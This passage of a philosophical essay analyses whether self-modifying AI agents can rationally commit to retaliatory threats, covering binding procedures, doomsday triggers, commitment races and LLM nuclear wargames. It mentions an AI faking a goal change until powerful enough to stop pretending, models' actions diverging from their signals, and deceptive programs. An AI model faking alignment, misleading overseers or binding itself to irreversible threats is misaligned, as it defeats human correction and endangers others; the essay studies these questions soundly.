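Suppose the agent leaves itself a note to retaliate, which it will reread if a challenger attacks. It can delete the note at any time, check whether an alarm is real before acting, and make plans based on the note, perhaps by keeping its weapons in repair. If it rereads the note after an attack, agrees with it and retaliates, it has made its own decision. The note then records an intention, much as a diary might.

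But the agent can write down a resolution without having formed one. If it maximizes at every choice, the note is neither an intention nor a device, because the agent can foresee that after an attack it will read the note, compare 4 with 0 and delete the instruction. Adding a sentence to a file therefore does not solve Kavka's puzzle, and challengers who understand the agent can foresee the deletion too.

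The best argument for calling the note a device is that an agent may begin a session remembering nothing except what its notes contain. It then follows an instruction it can't remember writing, simply because the instruction is in its notes. If the agent would obey a forged note just as readily, the note is a device. But forgetting why one made a resolution isn't enough to turn it into a device. People often stick to plans after forgetting their reasons, because they trust that they had some, and Bratman thinks it can be rational to keep an intention without going over the reasons again. Whether the note is an intention or a device depends on whether the agent would notice a good reason to stop following it.

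If the agent assesses its notes, Parfit's criticism applies in full, because the agent could have let the attack go and kept 4 just by disregarding a line in a file. If it obeys its notes blindly, the criticism must instead be directed at the habit of obeying them, which may have been a good or bad one to have.

### Retraining

An agent that followed MacIntosh's advice might instead train itself until it wanted to retaliate against attackers. The training itself produces a desire rather than an intention, and the agent can then form the intention to retaliate in the ordinary way. Even if the agent can reverse the training, it has no more reason to do so than the defender had to reverse her new preferences.

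This agent also passes the other tests if it wants to punish people who have really attacked it. It will want to know whether an alarm is false, and it will plan ahead to retaliate effectively. When it retaliates, it does what it judges best. MacIntosh prefers this interpretation of Gauthier's dispositions for the same reason. Nothing holds the agent back from what it wants, so the act is voluntary, but it is no longer a case of constraint.

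Eric Cave (1998), in *Habituation and Rational Preference Revision*, considers agents who would get more of what they now want if they wanted something else, but whose basic preferences do not change just because they see this. People take time to become habituated to new preferences. Retraining might play the role of habituation for an AI agent.

The case for calling the result a device is stronger here than it was for the notes. Training might give the agent a reflex instead of a desire, and in most attacks the two would look alike. Mintoff takes from the philosopher Scott Shapiro two ways people can become unable to decide otherwise. In repression, they stop considering the reasons against an act. In disinhibition, they know those reasons but can no longer resist the pressure to act, like the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments who kept obeying orders to give what they believed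 were electric shocks. After training, an agent might likewise be unable to consider the case for restraint, or it might state that case accurately and retaliate anyway.

We could tell an intention from a device by giving the agent new information. An agent that wants to punish attackers will stop if it learns that nobody attacked, and will use a more effective punishment if it learns of one. An agent with a trained reflex will respond to the alarm as before, whatever it learns, so the reflex is a doomsday device built into the agent.

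The objections critics can raise also depend on whether the agent has a desire to retaliate or only a reflex. If it has the desire, they can raise only the objections that apply to MacIntosh's defender, who at least does what she most prefers. If it has only a reflex, Mintoff would say that the retaliation is not an intentional action, and so is neither rational nor irrational. But he thinks people who disable their own deliberation in this way become irrational, because they can no longer let relevant information affect their decisions. MacIntosh allows that someone who could not acquire the preference for retaliating might still have reason to acquire the mechanism.

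### A procedure that treats past resolutions as binding

An agent might rewrite its decision procedure, without changing its preferences, so that it keeps its resolutions. Unlike an agent that chooses policies, it must first have made a resolution.

The answer depends on how binding the agent's resolutions are. If nothing could ever lead the agent to set one aside, its case resembles one Mintoff discusses, in which a woman decides in the normal way to answer the door and then makes herself unable to revoke the decision. She seems to have a real intention, since she wants to answer the door and plans how to get there. But he argues that opening it is mere behaviour, because an event is an intentional action only if something in the agent's mind both causes and justifies it. Her belief that opening the door is best might justify opening it, but doesn't cause her to, because she would open it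 even if she stopped believing this. Her intention does cause the act, but can't justify it if only desires and preferences give people reasons.

Gauthier would reject that last assumption, and Mintoff adopts it only for the sake of argument, so Mintoff's argument doesn't settle whether an absolutely binding procedure is a device. But even on Gauthier's view, an agent that would keep a resolution after learning that it was responding to a false alarm would not be deliberating well.

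It would be better to design the procedure so that the agent reopens a resolution when it learns something it had not allowed for, such as a false alarm, an offer of peace, or the attacker's loss of control over its own weapons. The attack itself would not count, because the agent considered that possibility when it made the resolution. This agent is revocably resolute in Mintoff's sense. It can see that letting the attack go would be worth 4, but it judges that it should keep its resolution anyway. Such a resolution is an intention, and Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether it is rational for this kind of agent to act on it.

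A designer might try to get the same result more simply, by making the agent value its own steadfastness. Sobel suggested that ordinary people are partly like this. If sticking to a resolution were worth an extra 5 to the agent, it would choose retaliation at 5 over restraint at 4. Mintoff uses the driver example to show that this method can make an agent keep a decision it has good reason to change. Suppose that both highways are worth 10 to the driver, and that having decided on the 101 adds 2 to its value. He then learns that a new stretch of the other highway has made it worth 11. He would have chosen that highway if he had known this earlier, and he would lose nothing by changing his mind, but he stays with the 101 because it is now worth 12 to him. A rule about when to reconsider avoids this problem, because it can require the driver to reconsider whenever he learns something that would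 have changed his decision.

The best objection to calling the binding procedure an intention is that an agent that can rewrite its code can also remove the rule about resolutions. After an attack, removing the rule would be worth 4 and keeping it would be worth 0. MacIntosh's dilemma therefore applies to the procedure too. If the agent can remove the rule, it seems that it should, and if it has locked the code so that it can't, the rule looks like a device that restrains the agent rather than an intention.

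A defender of the procedure can answer that the agent uses its existing procedure to decide whether to edit its code, and that this procedure gives it no reason to reconsider. The agent's ability to remove the rule is then no different from a person's ability to break an appointment. This answer is consistent and supports the verdict that the agent has an intention, but it does not show that the agent is right. Bratman limits his own theory to avoid something like "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's name for following a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. An agent that retaliates after its threat has failed, for no further benefit, is clearly open to the same charge.

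### A separate trigger

Finally, the agent might build a doomsday device, a program that watches for an attack and retaliates without further input from the agent. The agent cannot recall the program once it is running. It can plan around the program, as it might plan around the weather, but it does not work out how to carry out the retaliation. The program can run even if the agent no longer exists.

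Critics can still assess the decision to install the program by asking whether it made attacks less likely, how often it would respond to false alarms, and whether something less dangerous would have worked as well. The agent also remains responsible for what the program does. MacIntosh gives the example of a man who puts a slow poison in someone's soup and has a change of heart after the victim has drunk it. There is no antidote, and the victim dies. The poisoner killed the victim freely and voluntarily, even though he did not choose to do so after the victim drank the soup.

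MacIntosh also constructs the best argument that the retaliation is an action after all. The agent wanted a mechanism that would retaliate if someone attacked. If an attack comes and the mechanism does nothing, the agent never had what it wanted. So if there is an attack, the retaliation must be part of what satisfies the agent's preference. If we count behaviour as one action when it satisfies one preference, the retaliation is the last part of a long action that began with installing the program. Since installing the program was rational and voluntary, the retaliation is too.

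This may be a reasonable way to count actions, and it helps explain why the poisoner is a killer. But it doesn't give Gauthier what he needs, because the agent made its only choice before the attack. When the program runs, the agent would stop it if it could. Parfit could accept the whole argument about responsibility and still regard the retaliation as an unwelcome side effect of a good bet.

The verdict changes if the agent has an off switch and enough time to use it. The agent then faces the original choice again, with a payoff of 4 if it stops the program and 0 if it doesn't, and critics can call a decision to leave the program running irrational. Challengers who know about the switch will expect the agent to use it, so an agent that wants to deter them has a reason to leave the switch out, although it then can't stop the program after a false alarm.

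A related objection comes up in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. In a later paper defending some uses of them, MacIntosh reports O'Connell's argument that the moment before a weapon kills someone is the last chance to reconsider, so people who leave no human to decide at that moment have arguably abdicated moral and legal responsibility for the killing. This doesn't seem quite right about responsibility, since the poisoner has no later chance to reconsider and is still to blame. The objection is more convincing as a reason to keep the chance to reconsider.

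In a note in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, Vorobej says that he and Gauthier leave aside external factors of this kind. A trigger would leave no later choice for them to disagree about.

In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour use game theory to study nuclear deterrence, and they object to Gauthier's claim that a country can deter aggression without precommitting itself. They say a threat that isn't credible is empty and invites attack. In their view, his calculation makes sense only if precommitments ensure that the retaliator will carry out its threats.

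This requires more certainty than deterrence does. In the running example, a challenger does better to hold back if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 0.375. A precommitment also doesn't have to be a separate trigger, because an agent that has visibly retrained itself to want retaliation is just as predictable. But Brams and Kilgour are right about an agent that maximizes at every choice and has only written a resolution in its notes. Its challengers can predict that it will delete the resolution once they attack.

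## Whether it pays when others can see the change and change themselves

On most of the views compared so far, becoming a threat-fulfiller can be a good bet for the defender, even if those views condemn retaliation. The figures behind this are 9.0 for a known threat-fulfiller and 6.4 for an ordinary defender, assuming that challengers notice what the defender has become and don't change themselves in response.

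### How visible the change must be

Suppose that a challenger notices the change with probability *v*. The defender expects 9.0 if he notices and, as before, only 4.0 if he doesn't. The change is therefore worth:

*v* × 9.0 + (1 − *v*) × 4.0 = 4 + 5*v*

This is more than 6.4 only if *v* exceeds 0.48, so the defender can gain even if slightly more than half of challengers miss the change.

The change has to be far more visible to be worthwhile if retaliating would leave her with −100. Suppose again that challengers who know about this threat attack with probability 0.01. She then expects 8.9 if they know about it and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−100) = −56 if they don't. Her expected payoff from changing is therefore −56 + 64.9*v*, and the change is worthwhile only if *v* exceeds 0.96.

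Challengers may also make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary defender for a threat-fulfiller. Being feared while still able to let an attack go is worth 9.4 to her. If this happens with probability *m*, an ordinary defender expects 6.4 + 3*m*. When *m* is 0.2, she expects 7.0 without changing, so changing is better only if *v* exceeds 0.6. Gauthier's condition for constrained maximizers likewise depends on how often people read each other correctly and how often they are fooled.

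False alarms also raise the threshold for *v*. If the defender retaliates by mistake in a proportion *f* of the encounters in which nobody attacks, the change is worth (1 − *f*) × (4 + 5*v*). *v* has to exceed about 0.55 with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 0.8 with a rate of 20 percent.

### The temptation to fake it

An ordinary defender might pretend to be a threat-fulfiller. If challengers believe her with probability *s*, and a failed attempt leaves her no worse off, faking is worth 6.4 + 3*s*. A real change is better only if *v* is greater than 0.48 + 0.6*s*. If faking works half the time, more than 78 percent of challengers must notice a real change for it to be better than faking. If faking works more than about 87 percent of the time, a real change is worse even when every challenger notices it.

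So the change must be hard to imitate as well as easy to see. If challengers can't tell a real threat-fulfiller from a good imitation, *s* equals *v*, and faking is always the better choice.

Faking works only if there are enough real threat-fulfillers. A challenger who follows the payoffs in the table holds back if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 0.375. Deterrence can therefore survive even if five out of eight defenders who look like threat-fulfillers are fakers. If the proportion were any higher, challengers would attack all of them. Fakers would then get 4 and real threat-fulfillers would get 0, so the disposition would no longer pay for those who actually had it.

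In the story about a paperclip maximizer, Miller and colleagues describe a system with this problem. It has changed its goals to include human welfare, but its programmers may suspect that it is faking the change until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. So it makes the code for its utility function easier for humans to understand, without changing the function. Later it meets other systems that spend much of their new resources looking for ways to seem trustworthy, whether they are or not. An agent that can make its code easier to read might also be able to make it misleading, so the ability to rewrite itself doesn't guarantee a high *v* or a low *s*.

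### When the challenger can change too

Suppose that both parties can read each other's dispositions with certainty and always act to maximize their payoffs unless a disposition prevents it. The defender can stay as she is or become a threat-fulfiller, who will retaliate against any attack. The challenger can be responsive, working out what she will do and choosing his best reply, or become a threat-ignorer, who attacks regardless. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the challenger's second.

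| | Responsive challenger | Threat-ignorer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defender | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Threat-fulfiller | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither party would do better by changing alone. In one stable outcome, the defender is a threat-fulfiller and the challenger is responsive. She would get 4 instead of 10 if she went back to being ordinary, and he would get 0 instead of 5 if he ignored her threat. In the other, the defender is ordinary and the challenger is a threat-ignorer. She would get 0 instead of 4 if she became a threat-fulfiller, and he already gets 8, his best result.

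The challenger can gain by becoming a threat-ignorer if the defender sees the change before she settles what she will be. Her best reply to a challenger who will attack regardless is to remain ordinary, so he gets 8 instead of the 5 he would get if she had changed first. Like her, he gains from binding himself because it influences the other's choice. If she has already settled what she will be, he has good reason to stay responsive, since a threat-ignorer does no better than a responsive challenger against an ordinary defender and worse against a threat-fulfiller.

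The party who binds itself first therefore gets its preferred outcome, provided the other can see this and still has a choice. If each binds itself before seeing what the other did, he attacks, she retaliates, and both get 0.

Suppose the defender has to choose without knowing whether the challenger is already a threat-ignorer. If *q* is the probability that the challenger is one, becoming a threat-fulfiller has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *q*), compared with 4 for staying ordinary, so she should take the risk only if *q* is below 0.6. If retaliation would leave her with −100 rather than 0, *q* would have to be below about 0.055. The original comparison of 9.0 with 6.4 left out this risk because it treated the challengers' habits as fixed.

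The slave on Parfit's island won his freedom by changing after the master had, despite the advantage of moving first, because the master could still decide each time whether to make a threat. The defender in the table has no such choice, because her threat covers every attack. If she could withhold the threat after seeing that the challenger would ignore it, he could change second and still get 8. She therefore has a reason to give up that choice as well. Parfit remarks that the master was foolish not to have threatened in advance to disregard any change in the slave.

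### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) generalised this problem in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier bad behaviour led to their present options. Such agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. He calls them bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

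For Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that commits next year can still be first if another agent predicts the commitment today and adapts to it. So an agent might lose the race by learning too much too soon, because once it knows about the other's commitment, its best reply is to give way.

Updateless agents face the problem too, since becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent with unlimited reasoning power could first work out the consequences of every policy, but a real agent has to decide how long to think before it commits, and others may be predicting its decisions while it thinks.

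Suppose the defender can either bind herself now or first check whether the challenger has already bound himself, and there is a 10 percent chance that he has. If she binds herself now, she expects 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. If she checks first, she avoids a clash, but he may bind himself while she is checking. Let *w* be the probability that he does so if he hasn't already. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (10 − 6*w*), or 9.4 − 5.4*w*, which is less than 9.0 once *w* exceeds about 0.074. Even a small chance that he binds himself while she checks therefore makes it better for her to bind herself without checking, although she then accepts a 10 percent chance that both of them get 0.

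Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with two AI systems that commit to punishing bullies before agreeing on what bullying is. One treats demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

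Suppose systems A and B can divide 100 units, and A has no use for more than 60. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets 62.5 percent of its maximum, so A gets 37.5 and B gets 62.5. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, A demands 50 and B demands 62.5. Each then regards the other as a bully, and they have committed themselves to a fight even though neither meant to exploit anyone.

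A natural objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo agrees that they will weigh the benefits of thinking longer against those of committing sooner, but he worries that the latter will make them commit before they are wise enough to see what is wrong with the commitment. They would all do better if they all waited, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

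The objection is stronger when a clash would be catastrophic. If the defender would get −100 from a clash, and there is still a 10 percent chance that the challenger has already bound himself, binding herself now is worth 9.0 − 10 = −1. Checking first is worth at least 4, however likely she is to lose the race, so a sensible agent would wait. But to see this, it must realise that a clash is possible and estimate the probability fairly well, and an agent that commits early may not have learned enough to do either.

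Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a lasting and devastating commitment just by altering its code, which people can't do. It might also find it easier to prove it had done so. Some systems may have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where nobody is in charge, and that we should want AI systems to do better.

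Kokotajlo also considers the suggestion that any system foolish enough to accept the argument for committing immediately would accept many other silly arguments, and so would be harmless. He hopes so but wouldn't rely on it. His caution seems right, because the argument is not obviously silly. In the calculation above, the defender's maximizing choice is to bind herself blindly. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and he doesn't estimate in his post how likely they are.

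A compulsory delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it might help. Either party could then withdraw its commitment after seeing what the other had announced, which would prevent the accidental clash between A and B. But both would have to accept the arrangement before either had bound itself in some other way, and they might then compete over what to announce or when to withdraw.

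### Agents that read each other's code

Programs can avoid some of these difficulties by inspecting each other before they act. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then returns an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could get a better payoff by changing only their own program.

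In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise, so both get 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once.

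A harmless difference in wording would lead this program to defect. *FairBot* avoids this by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains. Given enough time to search, two FairBots find such proofs and cooperate, rather than getting stuck waiting for each other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which implies that if a system can prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate", it can prove that both cooperate. FairBots satisfy the condition, because each would cooperate if it found a proof that both do.

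If the defender's program retaliates against every attack, a challenger's program can read this and stay away. The defender doesn't have to persuade anyone that she is sincere. But making programs visible doesn't settle which of the two stable outcomes will occur. The following pairs are both program equilibria:

- The defender's program always retaliates, and the challenger's program attacks only if it finds that the defender's would not retaliate. They get 10 and 5.
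- The challenger's program always attacks, and the defender's program retaliates only against programs that the prospect of retaliation would have deterred. They get 4 and 8.

If each player submits the program from its preferred pair, the challenger's program attacks, the defender's program retaliates, and both players get 0. Players who submit their programs at the same time therefore still risk a clash. If they can revise their programs after seeing each other's, each again tries to be the first to commit to not revising.

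### Making failed threats less harmful

Some researchers have looked for ways to make clashes less harmful rather than prevent every one. One proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an added concern for something it did not originally value, so that others will threaten this thing instead of what the agent already cared about. The agent has to mind losing it as much as it would have minded the original harm. The agent must also respond to threats against the surrogate as it would have responded to the original threats, or the threatener will have no reason to change targets.

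Suppose the challenger owns a worthless token and changes himself so that he would hate losing it as much as he now hates the harm from retaliation. The defender can then threaten to destroy the token instead of retaliating, and this threat deters him as effectively as the original one did. He still attacks in one case out of ten, and she destroys the token. By his original preferences, he has lost nothing and gets 8 instead of 0, so his expected payoff by those preferences rises from 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3. The defender's expected payoff is still 9.0 if destroying the token is as bad for her as retaliating was, and higher if it is less bad.

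This idea is attractive because it can help one party without harming the other. It resembles MacIntosh's remedy, but here the party facing the threat changes what he wants. It has the same weakness as the defender's change, because the challenger would do better by pretending to care about the token. He could then attack and get 8 every time. A defender who suspects this will keep threatening the original target.

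The challenger would also have to make sure that his new concern didn't attract threats from people who couldn't have harmed him before. A defender who had already committed herself to the original form of retaliation would ignore the token, so a surrogate goal needs to be in place before others commit themselves. Even then, it doesn't determine who gives way.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that if AI agents can't make credible commitments, they may miss agreements that would benefit everyone. If they can, they may use this power for threats and extortion, or bind themselves to something that turns out to be a mistake. The report recommends research on limiting agents' power to commit themselves and on keeping humans in the loop, but also on letting agents simulate and inspect one another.

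These recommendations conflict. It is easier for a defender to make both promises and threats if others can inspect her code. If a human can overrule her, she is less likely to act on a disastrous mistake, but others have less reason to believe her promises and threats. On Gauthier's second view, it would be better if agents could commit themselves to assurances but not to ruinous threats. It is hard to see how a general limit on commitment could achieve this, because committing to either takes much the same ability.

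Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. Agents that faithfully serve different people, they note, can still conflict if those people's interests diverge. They recommend testing systems together, as some researchers have begun to do.

### Language models that threaten each other

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, issued a public signal and then privately chose an action. The signal could include a statement of what the model would do if its opponent acted in a certain way. Both sides chose their actions at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

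The models often did not do what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its immediate signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. When Claude's actions differed from its signals, they were harsher more often than milder. Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, where escalation moves from nuclear signalling to nuclear use, it exceeded them 70 percent of the time.

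Part of this contrast may come from how Payne measured a match. He gave each option a number, which the models couldn't see, and counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. Several conventional options are within 50 points of one another, while most neighbouring nuclear options are more than 50 points apart. So a model could act several steps away from its signal at the bottom of the scale and still match it, but near the top a single step usually counted as a mismatch.

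Conditional threats are closer to the defender's case. Payne counted 285, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with matching action, while Claude's actions matched its words more closely. Yet opponents de-escalated about as often after GPT-5.2's threats (27 percent) as after Claude's (29 percent). Payne thinks Claude's greater reliability affected how credible opponents judged it to be rather than what they did next.

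We can't tell from these figures how often a model carried out a threat after its opponent had defied it. Nor can we tell how much the threats achieved without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so carrying out a threat could benefit the side that made it. Some of these threats may therefore have been what Schelling calls warnings.

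The game's rules may also explain why nuclear threats so rarely worked. The side that held back tended to lose territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A model that gave way got no reward like the 5 that the defender's challenger gets for staying away. Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 18 percent of actions that used nuclear weapons, but gives 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in a separate count. Both figures are low, though the samples are small.

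GPT-5.2 was much more willing to escalate when a game had a deadline. It won 75 percent of its games with deadlines but lost every open-ended game against the other models. Opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 43 percent of the time in open-ended games and 67 percent of the time in games with deadlines. A challenger who judged its disposition from the open-ended games would have been badly wrong about how it acts under a deadline. This matters for *v* because an agent can be predictable in the situations where others have observed it and still surprise them in a new one.

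Gemini sometimes described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, and it was the only model that explicitly appealed to the "rationality of irrationality". The strategy did not work well, since Gemini won only a third of its games. Payne had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, so some of this behaviour came from the role Gemini was given.

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make it more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 twice chose something less than all-out nuclear war but reached it through such an accident. An opponent that was a threat-fulfiller bound to answer any such attack would have retaliated even though the escalation was accidental.

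*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether models show more restraint in languages with different cultural associations. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings and that newer models might behave differently.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can understand strategies written as code. They gave models 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88 percent of the programs correctly after the researchers removed the comments and descriptive class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled all the names in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that used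 randomness.

If challengers could read the defender this well, noticing a real change 88 percent of the time and mistaking an ordinary defender for a threat-fulfiller 12 percent of the time, the change would be worth 8.4, compared with about 6.8 for staying as she was. But if retaliation would leave her with −100, the change would be worth only about 1.1. So this accuracy would be high enough for a modest threat but far too low for an apocalyptic one. Predicting how a complicated agent will respond to a rare attack is probably also harder than predicting how a short program will treat a cooperator.

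In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs itself. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Two copies each submitted a program, the programs played ten rounds, and the copies could then study each other's code before writing new programs. Each copy submitted ten programs per run, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times.

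The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. They made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write misleading programs with any frequency, according to GPT-4o, which classified the strategies. Cooperative copies lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. This is mildly encouraging evidence that faking gains little when others can read the code, at least in a simple game with one model playing both sides.

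Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a population where more successful kinds became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the result depended on the population's initial mix of agents. In a more complicated game, where players collected coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoffs displaced both cooperators and deceivers. Being able to read each other's code therefore didn't guarantee a good outcome.

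The programs also inspected their opponents' code less after the first round of submissions, and relied more on how their opponents had behaved. That may be sensible in a repeated game, but it would not help a challenger who meets the defender only once and needs to know before he attacks how she will respond.

A different approach is to prove what programs will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies eight programs that can read each other, and proves the outcome for every pair in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. An AI agent produced some of the proofs. An opponent can therefore be certain what such programs will do, whereas o4-mini had 88 percent accuracy. Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do in every case, so a model could make a provable commitment only by handing the decision to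 a simpler program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did hand over their decisions in this way. Each program made the decisions for ten rounds, but the model that wrote it stayed the same and could replace it afterwards. The program was closer to a separate, temporary trigger than to a new disposition. Payne's models did not bind themselves even for one turn, since each could choose any action regardless of what it had announced. Neither experiment can show what a model would do if it could change its own preferences or decision procedure.

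The experiments also don't test the choice the philosophers disagree about, which is whether to carry out a threat after it has failed to deter, when doing so would leave you worse off. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes a defector by defecting gets 1 in that round instead of 0, so punishing requires no immediate sacrifice. To test the choice, an experimenter would have to let an agent rewrite itself, let a challenger inspect the result and attack, and then give the agent a chance to undo the rewrite before carrying out retaliation that would leave it worse off. Even then, it would be hard to know whether the agent cared about the payoffs or was only following an instruction to play a part.
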